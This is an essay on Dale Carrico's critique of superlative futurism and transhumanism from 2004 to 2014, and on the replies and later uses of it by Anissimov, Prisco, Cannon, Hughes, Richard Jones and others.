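# Dale Carrico's critique of superlative futurism: how it was received and what held up

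## What Carrico argued, 2004 to 2014

Dale Carrico is an American rhetorician who became known in the mid-2000s as a critic of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and bounded intelligence. He received his doctorate in rhetoric from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005 and taught there as a lecturer. He published most of his criticism on his blog, Amor Mundi ("love of the world"), which he named after the political theorist Hannah Arendt's personal motto. He criticized what he called superlative futurology, or superlativity, by which he meant talk of technology that promises to lift people out of human limits altogether. He argued that such talk makes it harder for a democracy to decide sensibly about existing technologies.

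Carrico knew the people he was attacking. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank run by transhumanists. One of its founders, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had earlier co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's membership organisation. In *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007), a running commentary on a magazine report from a transhumanist conference in Chicago, Carrico counted James Hughes, a socialist and leading transhumanist, among his friends and colleagues. Writing from the transhumanist side in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, Cannon (2008) said he knew of no opponent more familiar with the ideology.

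Hughes and Carrico both used the word "technoprogressivism", but they meant different things by it. Carrico used it for the view that technology serves progress when people share its costs, risks and benefits fairly and under democratic control. Hughes, whom Carrico quoted with some scorn in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), used it for left-of-centre techno-optimism and transhumanism. "Robot Cult" was Carrico's mocking label for organised transhumanists and the closely related singularitarians.

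Transhumanists of the 2000s hoped for medicine that would defeat ageing and for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build goods cheaply from the molecule up. Many also hoped for "uploading", the transfer of a person's mind into a computer. Singularitarians believed that smarter-than-human AI would arrive and transform history, and that people should work to make the outcome good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known figure at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it crucial that someone build a "friendly" superintelligence before anyone built a malevolent one. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov, who often debated Carrico on Carrico's blog, accepted Carrico's list of the movement's aims, calling superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance "a perfect summary of what we want and need". The movement was small. The World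 Transhumanist Association had grown from 2,000 members to almost 5,000 in seven years, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had recently given the cause $4 million.

### The definition and the scheme

In September 2007 Anissimov took Carrico to be someone who did not believe that technology could bring sweeping change. Carrico replied in *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007) that this was not what he meant by "superlative" at all, and he gave a definition in three parts:

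1. Superlativity fixes attention on an idealised far future, at the expense of the futures that grow out of present problems and the work people do on them.
2. It gives technology an exaggerated, transcendent meaning of a kind that people once found mainly in religion, and this leaves it open to capture by cult-like groups.
3. It invites people to identify with a particular future when they ought to be deliberating about it.

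Carrico was most interested in how these tendencies reinforce each other. A person whose identity depends on being saved in the distant future has little reason to negotiate with neighbours over next year's health budget.

A month later, Carrico's *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007) placed each of the three promises between a traditional attribute of God and a worldly good.

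| Attribute of God | Superlative promise | Worldly good |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth |

In each row, the promise in the middle gets its emotional pull from the religious idea on the left and whatever real content it has from the good on the right. With superlongevity, for example, any years people actually gain will come from research, clinics and access to treatment they have freely chosen. The promise of near-immortality draws its credibility from that medicine but leaves out the politics of who pays and who is treated. In later versions, Carrico replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation", a general boost to human powers, which matched omnipotence more closely.

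He also drew an argument from theology. Theologians never showed how omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness fit together. The power to do anything seems to rule out knowing everything in advance, and perfect goodness is hard to reconcile with either in a world that contains so much that is awful. Carrico concluded that any "posthuman" life would be finite too, and that people would never outgrow their need of one another. But the contradiction applies only to literal omniscience and omnipotence, which Carrico agreed no technology could deliver. A machine could be far more capable than any person without contradiction. The scheme therefore explains the appeal of the promises much better than it shows that they must fail.

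Carrico had a separate argument for people who said they only wanted more of what medicine and engineering already do. In *achievement of superlative futurology* (2009), he told Anissimov that if superlongevity just means better healthcare, nearly everyone is already in favour, and nobody needs a movement to say so. But if it means something at odds with medicine as it is practised, he argued, its supporters cannot claim the authority of doctors and researchers. He added that being told medicine will one day let people live for a thousand years does not help anyone working on a particular disease. He concluded that the three aims were hardly goals at all, and that people professed them to show that they belonged.

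### Five charges

In November 2007 Carrico condensed the critique into five charges, in a reply to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco that the IEET also carried on its site. Superlative talk of technology, he wrote:

1. is so unrealistic and sensational that it deranges public deliberation about science and technology when people urgently need to deliberate well;
2. inflames the irrational fears and fantasies about power that technology tends to stir up anyway;
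3. lends itself to faith-based groups and identity politics, which harm their members psychologically and endanger democracy;
4. encourages elitist, alarmist, escapist and reductionist attitudes that suit those who already hold power, whatever politics its advocates profess;
5. displays, in extreme form, the irrationality and authoritarianism of mainstream talk about "global development" and "technoscientific progress".

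Only the opening charge has much to do with whether the promises are realistic, but Carrico did sometimes argue about that directly, including in this same reply. Prisco had reasoned that nothing is supernatural, so bodies and minds are machines; that he himself was the information in his brain; and that engineers would therefore be able to upload people, probably by the end of this century or in the next. Carrico answered that science can study many things that are not machines, including organisms. He added that information always needs a material carrier, so it is doubtful that talk of a self "migrating" out of its body even makes sense. On cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, he argued that the absence of a soul does not show that anyone can recover a person from a frozen brain.

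Carrico's political charges rest on the democratic idea that people should have a say in the public decisions that affect them. If progress is an accumulation of technical powers that grows by itself, they have nothing to decide. He found an example of this view in the Chicago report. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom the reporter called the group's unofficial prophet, had told the audience, "I don't recall when we voted that there would be an internet." Carrico replied that campaigners for net neutrality and free software were already fighting over what kind of internet there would be. He made a similar point to Anissimov about poverty, arguing that the technical means to end it already existed and that the obstacles were greed, laziness and short-sightedness, which no new device would cure.

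Carrico also predicted that transhumanist organisations would receive a good deal of money from the rich and the military, because the movement's stress on expert rule and technical fixes suited both. He thought the movement's democrats would then lend respectability to its reactionaries, who would steer it.

### Fringe and mainstream

In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), Carrico gave two reasons for spending years criticizing a fringe of five thousand people. Powerful interests could easily take up its ideas in diluted form, and an extreme version of a way of thinking often shows more plainly than the respectable version how that thinking works. He compared this to reading Ayn Rand, the novelist of unbridled capitalism, which helps one understand free-market policy even though the officials who carry it out may never have opened her books. Similarly, he thought the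 Extropians, the libertarian transhumanists of the 1990s, mattered chiefly because they showed that decade's dot-com exuberance in concentrated form.

Carrico (2013) gave the fullest statement of his critique six years later in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, an article for the philosophy journal *Existenz*. He distinguished superlative futurism from mainstream futurology, which he found in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. Mainstream futurology deals in trends and scenarios. For Carrico, a trend is a story that someone puts together after the fact and then presents as a force, and a scenario is science fiction without the plot and characters, usually with a promise of profit attached. He argued that superlative futurists turn the same oversimplification and hype into a faith. Techno-immortalists, for example, offer eternal youth,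 while advertisers sell cream for younger-looking skin. Carrico called this fringe a "reductio ad absurdum" of conventional wisdom, meaning that it makes the absurdity of conventional wisdom obvious.

He gave examples of the harm the mainstream version does. He wrote that United States senators quoted futurologists on lengthening lives to justify raising the retirement age, though the life expectancy of working people at retirement was rising much more slowly. He also cited the chief executive of ExxonMobil, who had called climate change "an engineering problem" that would have an engineering solution.

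These cases show a similarity of language and habit, but they do not show that any senator or oil executive got an idea from a transhumanist. The Rand comparison suggests that Carrico did not think he needed to show such influence. In *the funhouse mirror has two faces* (2013), he still described transhumanism as a "minute, marginal, minority subculture" whose simple and dramatic stories brought it far more press than the substance of its claims deserved.

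### Existential risk

Carrico was especially suspicious of the phrase "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. In a statement that appears in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he objected that framing technology in these terms would "divert deliberation down corporate-militarist avenues". The avenues he named were geoengineering, gigantic infrastructure and centrally coordinated responses.

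*The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008) sets out the steps of the argument most clearly. If catastrophe is near and change is accelerating, there seems to be no time for ordinary politics. If the danger lies in software and robots, military research seems the natural thing to fund. And if only a few people understand the danger, they can claim the right to decide for everybody. Carrico likened the result to the rhetoric of the "war on terror", then widespread in the United States. He added that he was not denying that risks exist, and listed climate change, resource depletion and the spread of weapons as real ones.

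Carrico also objected more directly to the singularitarians' common claim that even a 5% chance of disaster from AI justified a great deal of effort. In a post of October 2007 he invented a Professor Zed, whose jungle laboratory might release a deadly "goofog", and asked for a billion dollars to stop him. The chance was small, but a billion people might die, or two billion, or five, since the fundraiser could make the number as high as he liked. Meanwhile treatable diseases went without money. Carrico thought the 5% figure was made up. His parody works against any threat whose probability is made up, but not against one for which there is independent evidence.

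He wanted a politics of the dangers already in view instead. In *Debating Singularitarians*, from the same month, he told Anissimov that anyone serious about dangerous machines should campaign against secret military budgets and for strict international conventions on automated weapons and malicious software. He also guessed that, if anyone could build a superintelligence, only "corporate-militarists" would have the resources, the will and the permission. If a small group like the Singularity Institute came close, he expected the authorities to shut it down and jail its staff.

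### What Carrico did not claim

Carrico expected technological change to be "enormously sweeping and transformative", although his critique is easily mistaken for hostility to technology or a prediction that nothing much would happen. In an essay that the P2P Foundation reprinted as *The political critique of superlativism*, he insisted on the importance of new genetic, prosthetic and cognitive medicine, of threats to network security and of nanoscale research. He rejected the idea that one could be for or against "technology in general", arguing that there were only particular technologies, each with its own winners and losers.

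Carrico also did not claim to be certain that the AI scenarios could not come true. When asked about molecular manufacturing, he agreed that it was logically possible but replied, "So what?", since countless other things were possible too. He was sure that if anything like superintelligence or radical life extension did arrive, it would come through a series of piecemeal struggles among the people it affected, and that earlier arguments about likely futures would not have helped them.

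His tone was often less guarded than these disclaimers. In the *Existenz* article he wrote that the champions of AI had always been wrong to think it was imminent, and that their idea of intelligence left out its bodily and social sides. He also wrote that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would no more produce a superintelligence any time soon than a growing heap of abacuses would. This was a forecast, although he said elsewhere that he did not make them.

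Carrico also had no sympathy for the religious and conservative opponents of human enhancement. He was an atheist and a vegetarian who wanted people to have safe access to unconventional medical treatments if they chose them. He gave the conservative position a matching name, "supernativity". He argued that transhumanists wanted to decide for others what counts as an improved human being, and bioconservatives what counts as a natural one. He called both positions eugenic because they overrode what informed, consenting people wanted for themselves.

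### Futurism as a symptom

Carrico's separate charges all rest on treating futurology as "symptomatic rather than predictive." He read claims about the future for what they showed about the people making them. He credited the physicist Richard Jones, who was making similar criticisms at the time, with the idea that futurism is really about present hopes and fears. Carrico also argued that the word "technology" often stands in for something else in these discussions, such as a fear of death or a wish to be rid of politics.

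Carrico's reading of "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 short story by Marc Stiegler that transhumanists were fond of, illustrates his method. Jack, a computer enthusiast, tells an unnamed woman that a coming Singularity will change the world beyond imagining. He also tells her that she will be immortal, that a headband will connect her to her computer, and that she can have an asteroid full of mansions to herself. Carrico noticed that Jack is quite calm about all this, and concluded that he does not find it unimaginable. He also noticed that progress in the story takes the form of products to buy. The woman buys rejuvenation pills, then genius pills, then robot bodies, and at each stage gives up a little more of her own body because "it just didn't seem to matter". Nobody in this future organises or votes. Carrico saw in the story a dream of consumption without politics and a dislike of the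 flesh, and this reading did not depend on whether robot bodies were feasible.

By 2013 he had extended the method from texts to the groups that produce them. He pointed out that transhumanists also paid dues, founded institutes and sought converts, so a reader should look at funders, membership and institutional history as well as arguments. One of his examples was Bostrom, who had gone on to direct the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford after the World Transhumanist Association and the IEET. Carrico saw the same preoccupations in all three under progressively more respectable names. He found much of Bostrom's philosophy interesting and allowed that it is "obviously best to analyze arguments on their merits", but he thought it fair to ask whether the papers were also promotional material for a movement. He knew the people concerned would take this badly, and wrote that what a critic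 regards as close reading "may feel like hate speech to a member of a futurist subculture". Several of them were already answering him.

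## How transhumanists and rationalists replied, 2007 to 2016

Much of the argument took place in the comment threads of Carrico's blog, and the most damaging objection came early, from an anonymous commenter. In September 2007 Anissimov had recommended to Carrico a short post, "Technology: Four Possible Perspectives", which sorted people by whether they expect technology to lead to extremely good outcomes, extremely bad ones, broadly neutral ones, or extremes of either kind. Carrico answered in *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* that all four positions were unserious because they spoke of technology in general and left out the people who fund, test, regulate and use it.

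The post's writer then joined the comments anonymously and protested that Carrico was reading too much into a deliberately brief text. The writer argued that anyone who makes predictions about the world and prefers some outcomes to others has a view on whether technology's effects will be good or bad, even if that is a crude way to put it. This argument seems right, and Carrico's reply that a text means more than its writer intended did not address it.

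### An argument about the world

Jamais Cascio, a futurist whose phrase "open futures" Carrico had borrowed for the post, restated the argument sympathetically. As he understood it, Carrico was rejecting simplification, not denying that molecular nanotechnology could happen or do wondrous things. As an example, Cascio cited a claim he had come across that nobody need worry about water or energy because nanotechnology would let people pave the deserts with solar panels and use the power to desalinate the sea. He pointed out that access to water and energy is already a political and economic problem, and that such a scheme would never get past its first environmental review. His example is plainer than anything Carrico wrote in the thread, and readers can check it.

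The anonymous commenter agreed that the world is messy but wanted to go case by case, because no general rule determines whether political problems have technological solutions. The commenter also thought that arguments that a smarter-than-human AI might foresee side effects better than people do deserved an answer "on the object level", meaning one about whether they were true. Carrico replied, "Ridicule is a perfectly appropriate response to the ridiculous." He told singularitarians to worry about existing malicious software instead of "made up non-risks", and ranked them below believers in radical life extension, who might at least bring more money into medical research.

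In the last comment of the thread, the commenter asked again for a critique "about the world itself rather than about people who hold particular beliefs". The commenter already accepted that singularitarianism is dangerous if its claims are false, so saying that would not be enough. The commenter wanted to know why the claims were false.

This reply hurt Carrico's case more than any other, because several of his charges depend on whether superintelligence is a real danger. He said that talk of it deranges public deliberation and draws attention away from real problems. That is true if the danger is imaginary, but if it is real, the same talk is a warning, and the people who laugh at it are the ones deliberating badly. Studying the motives of those who give the warning can't settle the question, because people who long for immortality or enjoy feeling important may still be right about what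 computers will do.

Anissimov made the same point a month later by imagining Carrico at the first atomic test, insisting that the bomb could not work because a working bomb would suit the neoconservatives. The bomb would explode anyway, Anissimov wrote, because "it obeys the laws of physics, not the laws of rhetoric". Carrico answered on Amor Mundi that the test had resulted from funding decisions, propaganda and international rivalry, and that rhetoric had shaped what people took the explosion to mean. This was true but did not address Anissimov's point, which was about whether the bomb would explode.

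Still, the bomb illustrates what a symptomatic reading can establish without answering the objection. Physics did not determine who would control the weapon, how much secrecy would surround it, or what governments would use it to justify. Similarly, a critic can show that a story about AI leaves out voters, flatters the people who fund it, or makes rule by experts look natural, and those findings hold whether or not the AI is ever built. They may also give outsiders a reason to check the storytellers' estimates more carefully.

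Carrico had one argument that addressed the claims themselves. He told Anissimov that before flight and nuclear weapons existed, the science behind them was far more solid than the science behind superintelligence on the timescales singularitarians had in mind. In 2009 he added on Amor Mundi that no scientific consensus had formed around the movement's assumptions, and that serious journals did not cite the people Anissimov called leaders, such as Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey. This was a fair reason at the time to doubt that superintelligence was close, but it did little to justify calling it a "non-risk", because the lack of a settled theory also undermines confident denials.

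Anissimov also complained that everything Carrico wrote was ad hominem. Carrico, who taught the fallacies to undergraduates, rejected this. He was right where he was writing about the movement's politics, because a movement's leaders and donors are evidence about its politics. The complaint was fair only where he used such evidence in place of an argument about what machines could do.

Carrico did better on some of the smaller points in the October thread. Anissimov said, without giving a reason, that the internet had been inevitable and only its details were open to negotiation. Carrico replied that it was "specifics all the way down", and that people had voted for the officials who spent public money building it. Anissimov also said that transhumanist organisations lived mostly on small donations. Carrico conceded this too readily, given Thiel's gift, but repeated his forecast of corporate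 and military money, which he now expected "quite soon".

Cascio had ended by asking Carrico for a short example of an argument that took the large effects of new technologies seriously without being superlative, and that nobody could dismiss as Luddism. Carrico came closest in October, in a reply to Anne Corwin, a software engineer sympathetic to transhumanism. She had written that life extension was just healthcare for old people that worked as it should. Carrico agreed, and said that the important question then became consent: whether medicine should steer everyone towards one standard of optimal health or offer people the changes they had freely chosen. That is a real example from medicine. For AI, his nearest equivalent was his advice to Anissimov that month to campaign for conventions on automated weapons.

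### Ordinary goals or articles of faith

Carrico answered Anissimov in 2009 that the three aims were either ordinary goals that nearly everyone already shared or articles of faith. In a comment on Amor Mundi, he shortened this to "vacuity or crazytown".

Carrico's dilemma applies to a real habit of argument. Anissimov called the three aims "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress", and in the next sentence asked, "why not try?" He was applying the confidence people have in everyday engineering to something nobody had any idea how to build. A believer who retreats to "better healthcare" when questioned, then returns to talking about immortality, is exploiting the ambiguity Carrico described.

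But the dilemma leaves out research that is at odds with current practice and is still science, and there is plenty of it. Carrico treated all such projects as faith and concluded that they had nothing to do with science. Anissimov's answer contained an example when he argued that gerontologists were neglecting the biochemical foundations of ageing, and that work on these could benefit patients "even if it never leads to an indefinitely extended lifespan". Not everyone accepted this claim about research priorities, so it was not vacuous, and evidence could count for or against it. Anissimov spoiled the point by exaggerating that most gerontologists saw ageing as a "mystical, unstoppable force". Carrico called that "utter nonsense" and did not address the question of priorities.

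Carrico's dilemma also doesn't cover people who treat superintelligence as a forecast. The claim that machines may one day outperform people at most intellectual work is stronger than the claim that software will improve, but nobody has to take it on faith. A person can hold it with more or less confidence depending on the evidence.

In the same thread, Anissimov asked how talk about friendly AI helped "incumbent interests" more than ordinary lobbying for deregulation did. He took the phrase to mean oil companies and arms makers. Carrico said he had made the case countless times and would not repeat it. The question was reasonable, because Carrico's published work explained how such talk could serve the powerful but offered little evidence that it had. Anissimov then argued that if the philosophy was as hollow as Carrico said, there was little danger of its influence growing. This argument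 was weaker, because hollow ideas often spread, particularly when they are useful to somebody.

A reader called Mitchell took a position that neither man made much allowance for. He thought de Grey and Yudkowsky were generally right about what technology could foreseeably do, but he found the sensibility around them "prone to all sorts of derangement". He called Carrico "the most helpful opponent transhumanism has ever had" and summed up the critique as "You cannot escape finitude, error, or politics." Carrico teased him for wanting a "go-slow approach to the techno-godhood project". Yet Mitchell's view is coherent, since a person can accept the forecasts and still think the people making them are irrational.

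### Giulio Prisco, in 2007 and 2016

Carrico won his exchange with Prisco fairly easily. In the reply on the IEET site that listed the five charges, he complained that Prisco's "Defense of Superlativity" linked to his work but addressed none of his actual criticisms. He also mocked Prisco's closing hope that the future "could be a beautiful and interesting place", which hardly anyone would dispute. Carrico overstated his complaint, because Prisco's case for uploading does bear on the charge that superlative promises are unrealistic. But Prisco argued only that uploading was possible in principle, and he relied on what he called his engineering intuition to predict when it would happen.

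Prisco (2016) returned to the argument nine years later in *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones*. He called himself an avid reader of Carrico's blog, through which he had found the physicist's book, and summed up one chapter as "Carrico minus insults". He wrote that Jones dealt with technical arguments while Carrico stuck to personal abuse. That was unfair to Carrico's arguments in 2007, when he had debated with Prisco whether bodies are machines and whether a self can be information.

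Jones had accused transhumanists of technological determinism, the belief that technologies develop by themselves. Prisco replied that he and like-minded transhumanists make plans, not predictions. When they say something "will" happen, they mean they intend to do it. This answers the charge well to the extent that it describes what transhumanists write, but Prisco's own 2007 essay contained a forecast, and so did the review, which called uploading "likely to be achieved by our grandchildren, or theirs". Anissimov had called his aims seemingly inevitable. Talk of plans also raises the questions Carrico wanted people to ask about who makes the plan, who pays for it and who can refuse.

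Prisco then turned Carrico's charge of intolerance back on him, writing that Carrico would not let people choose what they wanted and "claims the right to tell people what they must think". This accusation has little merit. Carrico had written in 2009 that he had no complaint about transhumanism as a "kooky poetical enterprise", and objected only when it passed itself off as science or tried to prevail over politics. Prisco also admitted that Carrico had no power to enforce anything. He attributed Carrico's views entirely to "hatred of libertarianism", the kind of explanation by motive that transhumanists had complained about for years.

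Prisco's argument about democracy was stronger. Jones had worried that radical ideas could distort scientific priorities. Prisco answered that transhumanists are citizens, and that citizens influencing public policy is usually called democracy. Carrico would have found this hard to dispute, since he wanted everyone affected by a technology to have a say in it. He could still object to people who present their hopes as neutral expertise, but not to their asking for research money like anybody else.

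Prisco also conceded a good deal in his review. He agreed with Jones that nobody then alive was likely to be uploaded, and he thought that superintelligent AI, molecular nanotechnology and the rest "aren't arriving anytime soon". He allowed that there was "something true" in the charge that transhumanism serves the powerful, though he thought others were using technology to hand power back. He described his own way of coping with death as "openly religious", a hope that future science would resurrect people from the past. This is strong support for Carrico's claim about religion, although Prisco spoke only for himself.

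### Transhumanism without superlatives

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon and a transhumanist, had no objection to the comparison with religion. In 2008 he accepted that superlatives match experience "only abstractly if at all", but argued that the same objection applied to Carrico's "faith in human finitude". He wrote that he had found the infinite in his experience at least as often as the finite, and neither in an absolute form. Cannon believed in a God who keeps gaining knowledge and power. This belief avoids Carrico's theological argument, which depends on a God who is already all-knowing and all-powerful. It doesn't show that people can have endless life, and Cannon offered it as a matter of faith and will.

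Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed that superlativity was "nonsensical and practically detrimental", but denied that transhumanism needed it. He argued that transhumanism without it would still be more than Carrico's technoprogressivism, because it would keep an aesthetic and a myth that can move people who would otherwise stop out of apathy. He expected something like transhumanism or Mormonism to outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation".

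Cannon was right that a transhumanist can do without guarantees and absolutes. But he saw the movement's strength in the features that Carrico considered cult-like, so the two men agreed about how transhumanism works but not about whether to welcome it. Carrico was more persuasive with a left-wing commenter who wanted enhancement to make people more diverse. Carrico told him that there were no special "transhumanist" technologies, only particular techniques with burdens and benefits to share out. The commenter eventually granted that they disagreed about little except what the word "transhumanism" meant and implied, and that the word had begun to look "a little redundant".

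James Hughes, whom Carrico quoted at length in a 2009 reply, defended the movement as a democrat. Hughes presented transhumanism as part of a three-hundred-year fight for the Enlightenment. He wanted a basic income so that automation would free people from work without impoverishing them, and he traced support for the idea back to Condorcet and Tom Paine. He described the singularitarians as a millennialist subculture. Carrico also favoured a basic income, and had sat next to Hughes on a panel about it in 2005, but he thought Hughes had mistaken the movement's fringe for its mainstream. He argued that few transhumanists supported a basic income and that an overwhelming majority believed in some version of the singularity. Anissimov estimated that less than half were really concerned about the singularity. None of the three had figures to support their claims about what transhumanists believed.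 Carrico was more convincing on the history, because a few remarks by Condorcet and Diderot about long life do not turn resistance to transhumanism into resistance to the Enlightenment.

Hughes also criticized the movement from within. The New Atlantis reported that, in one of a series of posts, he argued that transhumanists were torn between fatalistic beliefs in progress and in doom, and looked for a middle way. Carrico asked Michel Bauwens, who worked with transhumanists on open-source projects, what was supposed to be excellent about the piece. In his reply, *Transhumanism and Adorno* (2010), Bauwens was pleased that someone in the movement was "at least acknowledging that they have a problem". In the same month, Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010) quoted a warning that transhumanists' belief in government by reason could "validate technocratic authoritarianism".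 Carrico had been saying this for years, but that does not show that anyone took it from him.

Hughes did win the contest over the word "technoprogressive", which he used in the title of *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (2009). Carrico later told a commenter that he had stopped using the term when he realised transhumanists were using it in their publicity.

### Rationalist silence and Carrico's tone

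Rationalists mostly ignored Carrico. Searches of LessWrong and of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed, turn up no post or thread about him. The closest thing to a rationalist reply came from Anissimov, who called the Singularity Institute "our org". Carrico and his readers wrote more about the rationalists. In the comments on Amor Mundi's *Advice to a Sad Robot Cultist* (2013), one of his regular readers attacked the LessWrong maxim that "politics is the mind-killer", which he thought the forum used to keep out unwelcome views. Carrico added that people who claim to be above politics usually end up defending the status quo. The maxim may help explain why LessWrong ignored him, since the forum was wary of political argument and his criticism was almost entirely political.

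Carrico's insults did not drive Anissimov or Prisco away, but they gave both an easy reason to dismiss his argument as name-calling. He called singularitarians "just this side of batshit crazy", and when Corwin asked whether he really meant the talk of cults and would-be gurus, he said that he meant it literally. Anissimov, who read the blog fairly regularly, admitted that it sometimes hurt his feelings, "but not as much as it used to". Prisco remembered laughing for ten minutes at a string of insults aimed at him.

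Potential allies also objected to Carrico's tone. The P2P Foundation called his points "very valid and important" but regretted that his harsh style made transhumanists revile him. Bauwens (2009), in *trashing transhumanism*, recommended reading him despite his "rhetorical excesses". A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal hostile to transhumanism, thought one of his tirades "pretty much spot-on" but said the phrase "Robot Cultists" made him sound "as insular as his targets".

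Others found him hard to read. Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology whose work Carrico admired, said he had to read one sentence about ten times to make sense of it. "Dammit, Dale, must you write this way?" he asked, and suggested fewer syllables. Carrico replied that the sentence seemed perfectly clear to him and that his attempts to simplify only made things worse. He said he was perhaps most useful to people who could translate him for others. Prisco thought Jones had translated Carrico in this way, and that readers would take the polite version more seriously than the original. Carrico (2015) was "enormously gratified" that Jones had taken his politics seriously.

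## Critics who used the argument or reached it again, 2008 to 2026

Several readers restated Carrico's argument, though most of them already had a critique of their own. The writer who recommended him on the P2P Foundation's blog had worked on *TechnoCalyps*, a three-hour documentary about transhumanism, in 1997 and 1998. That work convinced the writer that transhumanism was largely a religious project whose supporters would not admit it, a claim Carrico made years later. The writer credited Carrico instead with persistently pointing out the political dangers.

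The blog reprinted Carrico at length, but the foundation did not adopt his tactics. Carrico wanted people to expose and marginalise transhumanists whenever they presented their views as scientific or democratic. The foundation preferred to look for common ground and was willing to work with transhumanists who were democrats. This was reasonable, since Carrico and Hughes agreed on policies such as a basic income.

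Carrico also had a reader on the right, a writer for The New Atlantis who found one of his tirades nearly correct. The writer objected to the phrase "Robot Cultists" because transhumanists cared more about biological enhancement than about robots or AI. A commenter disagreed, saying that transhumanists had long counted on smarter-than-human AI to deliver everything else, and that without it "the party is over". The commenter's view has held up better, since later critics of the same circles wrote mostly about AI.

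The New Atlantis writer also disagreed with Carrico about paradise. Carrico had written that almost everyone would like to live there and that few are foolish enough to think wishing will produce it. The writer thought many people would turn utopia down, even given the chance. Conservative critics like this one objected to the transhumanists' goal, whereas Carrico objected mainly to the promises and their politics.

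In *Bigger, better, faster, (Max) More!*, a review of the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, Paul Graham Raven (2014) took only a joke from Carrico, who had tweeted that "Transhumanism wants to be Scientology when it grows up". In the anthology, Aubrey de Grey compared calls for caution about life extension to a defence of ethnic cleansing by age. Raven replied that clean water, sanitation and free healthcare already lengthen lives, so anyone who thinks withholding such technologies is monstrous should start by distributing those. Carrico had made a similar point to Anissimov about poverty. Raven's version is more effective because it starts from a premise that de Grey accepted, although a transhumanist could still reply that society should pay for both.

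### Richard Jones's version

Jones, then a physics professor at the University of Sheffield, drew much more on Carrico in *Does transhumanism matter?*, a 2015 essay on his blog, Soft Machines. He had spent years explaining why molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading would not work as transhumanists imagined, and feared he had made little impression. Many scientists who shared his doubts thought the movement harmless, or even good publicity for science. Carrico's comparison of the fringe with the mainstream gave Jones a reason to think the movement mattered.

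Jones adopted most of Carrico's argument, including his insistence that there is no such thing as technology in general. He added that thinking otherwise does harm. People who imagine technology as one thing moving at one speed will see how fast computing and communications have advanced and assume that medicine and clean energy are advancing just as fast, when those fields urgently need to speed up. This claim about research policy can be tested against evidence and does not depend on anyone's motives.

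Jones also explained how a fringe could be useful to the powerful. He wrote that the super-rich of Silicon Valley treated transhumanist claims with respect, and that people could make a good living by telling the rich that they deserve their wealth and will have more of it. He said one could argue that transhumanism was "the state religion of Californian techno-neoliberalism", whose purpose was to justify the power of those who already had it. Carrico quoted the passage on his blog. But Jones did not name a decision that transhumanism had helped anyone justify, so he left Anissimov's old question about "incumbent interests" open.

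The two men differed over progress. Carrico had written that "There is no general optimization for every outcome", because every pursuit keeps people from other things they might have done. Jones agreed that nuclear power had not turned out too cheap to meter and that the internet seemed to be enabling universal surveillance. He concluded that people should have steered these technologies better, but maintained that there had still been progress. In the comments he described his grandmother's childhood in rural North Wales, with no electricity and hardly any healthcare. Her father, a quarry worker, had died young.

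Carrico called this his "least quibble" in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015). He wrote that he celebrated plenty of inventions, but he held to his test of fair shares. He refused to call a change progressive if earlier generations had been forced to make sacrifices for it, even when he had benefited from it himself. This standard leaves very little in industrial history that counts as progress, and makes it hard to say what Jones's family had gained. But Carrico was asking who had made the sacrifices, and pointing to a general rise in living standards does not answer that.

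A commenter called Jack objected that transhumanism was too varied to criticize as a whole, because a populariser like Kurzweil had little in common with a careful thinker like Bostrom. Later critics of this kind would meet the same objection. Jones answered that the movement was happy to accept Kurzweil's publicity and that he could not recall many prominent transhumanists repudiating him. That is a fair answer about the movement, but it does not address Bostrom's arguments. Jones later included the critique in his book *Against Transhumanism*, where Prisco described one chapter as "Carrico minus insults".

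### Scholars and a science writer

Academics have made little use of Carrico. Alexander Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, cites two of his texts, both on one page of a survey of earlier critics. Thomas borrows Carrico's description of bioconservatives as people who use "the natural" as a moral category. He also credits Carrico with coining "technoprogressive" and reports Carrico's view that progressives should never turn it into the name of a tribe. Thomas mainly argues that transhumanists treat technology as a neutral instrument and ignore the capitalism that shapes it. Carrico would have agreed, but Thomas bases his argument on the philosopher Theodor Adorno and on critical posthumanism, a school that questions the idea of the self-contained human individual.

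Emily Hoyle's sociology thesis, *Imagining Techno-Transcendence* (2024), does not list Carrico in its references, but her method resembles his. She analyses the television comedy *Upload*, in which a programmer fatally injured in a self-driving car agrees to live on as software, and a laser removes his head without spilling blood. Hoyle sees in this a male fantasy of giving birth to oneself, free of women and of flesh. Carrico had found a similar dislike of flesh in "The Gentle Seduction". But Hoyle works from feminist studies of science, which led her to ask what kind of man these stories flatter. She also declines to treat transhumanism as a social movement, whereas Carrico thought its dues and donors were part of the evidence.

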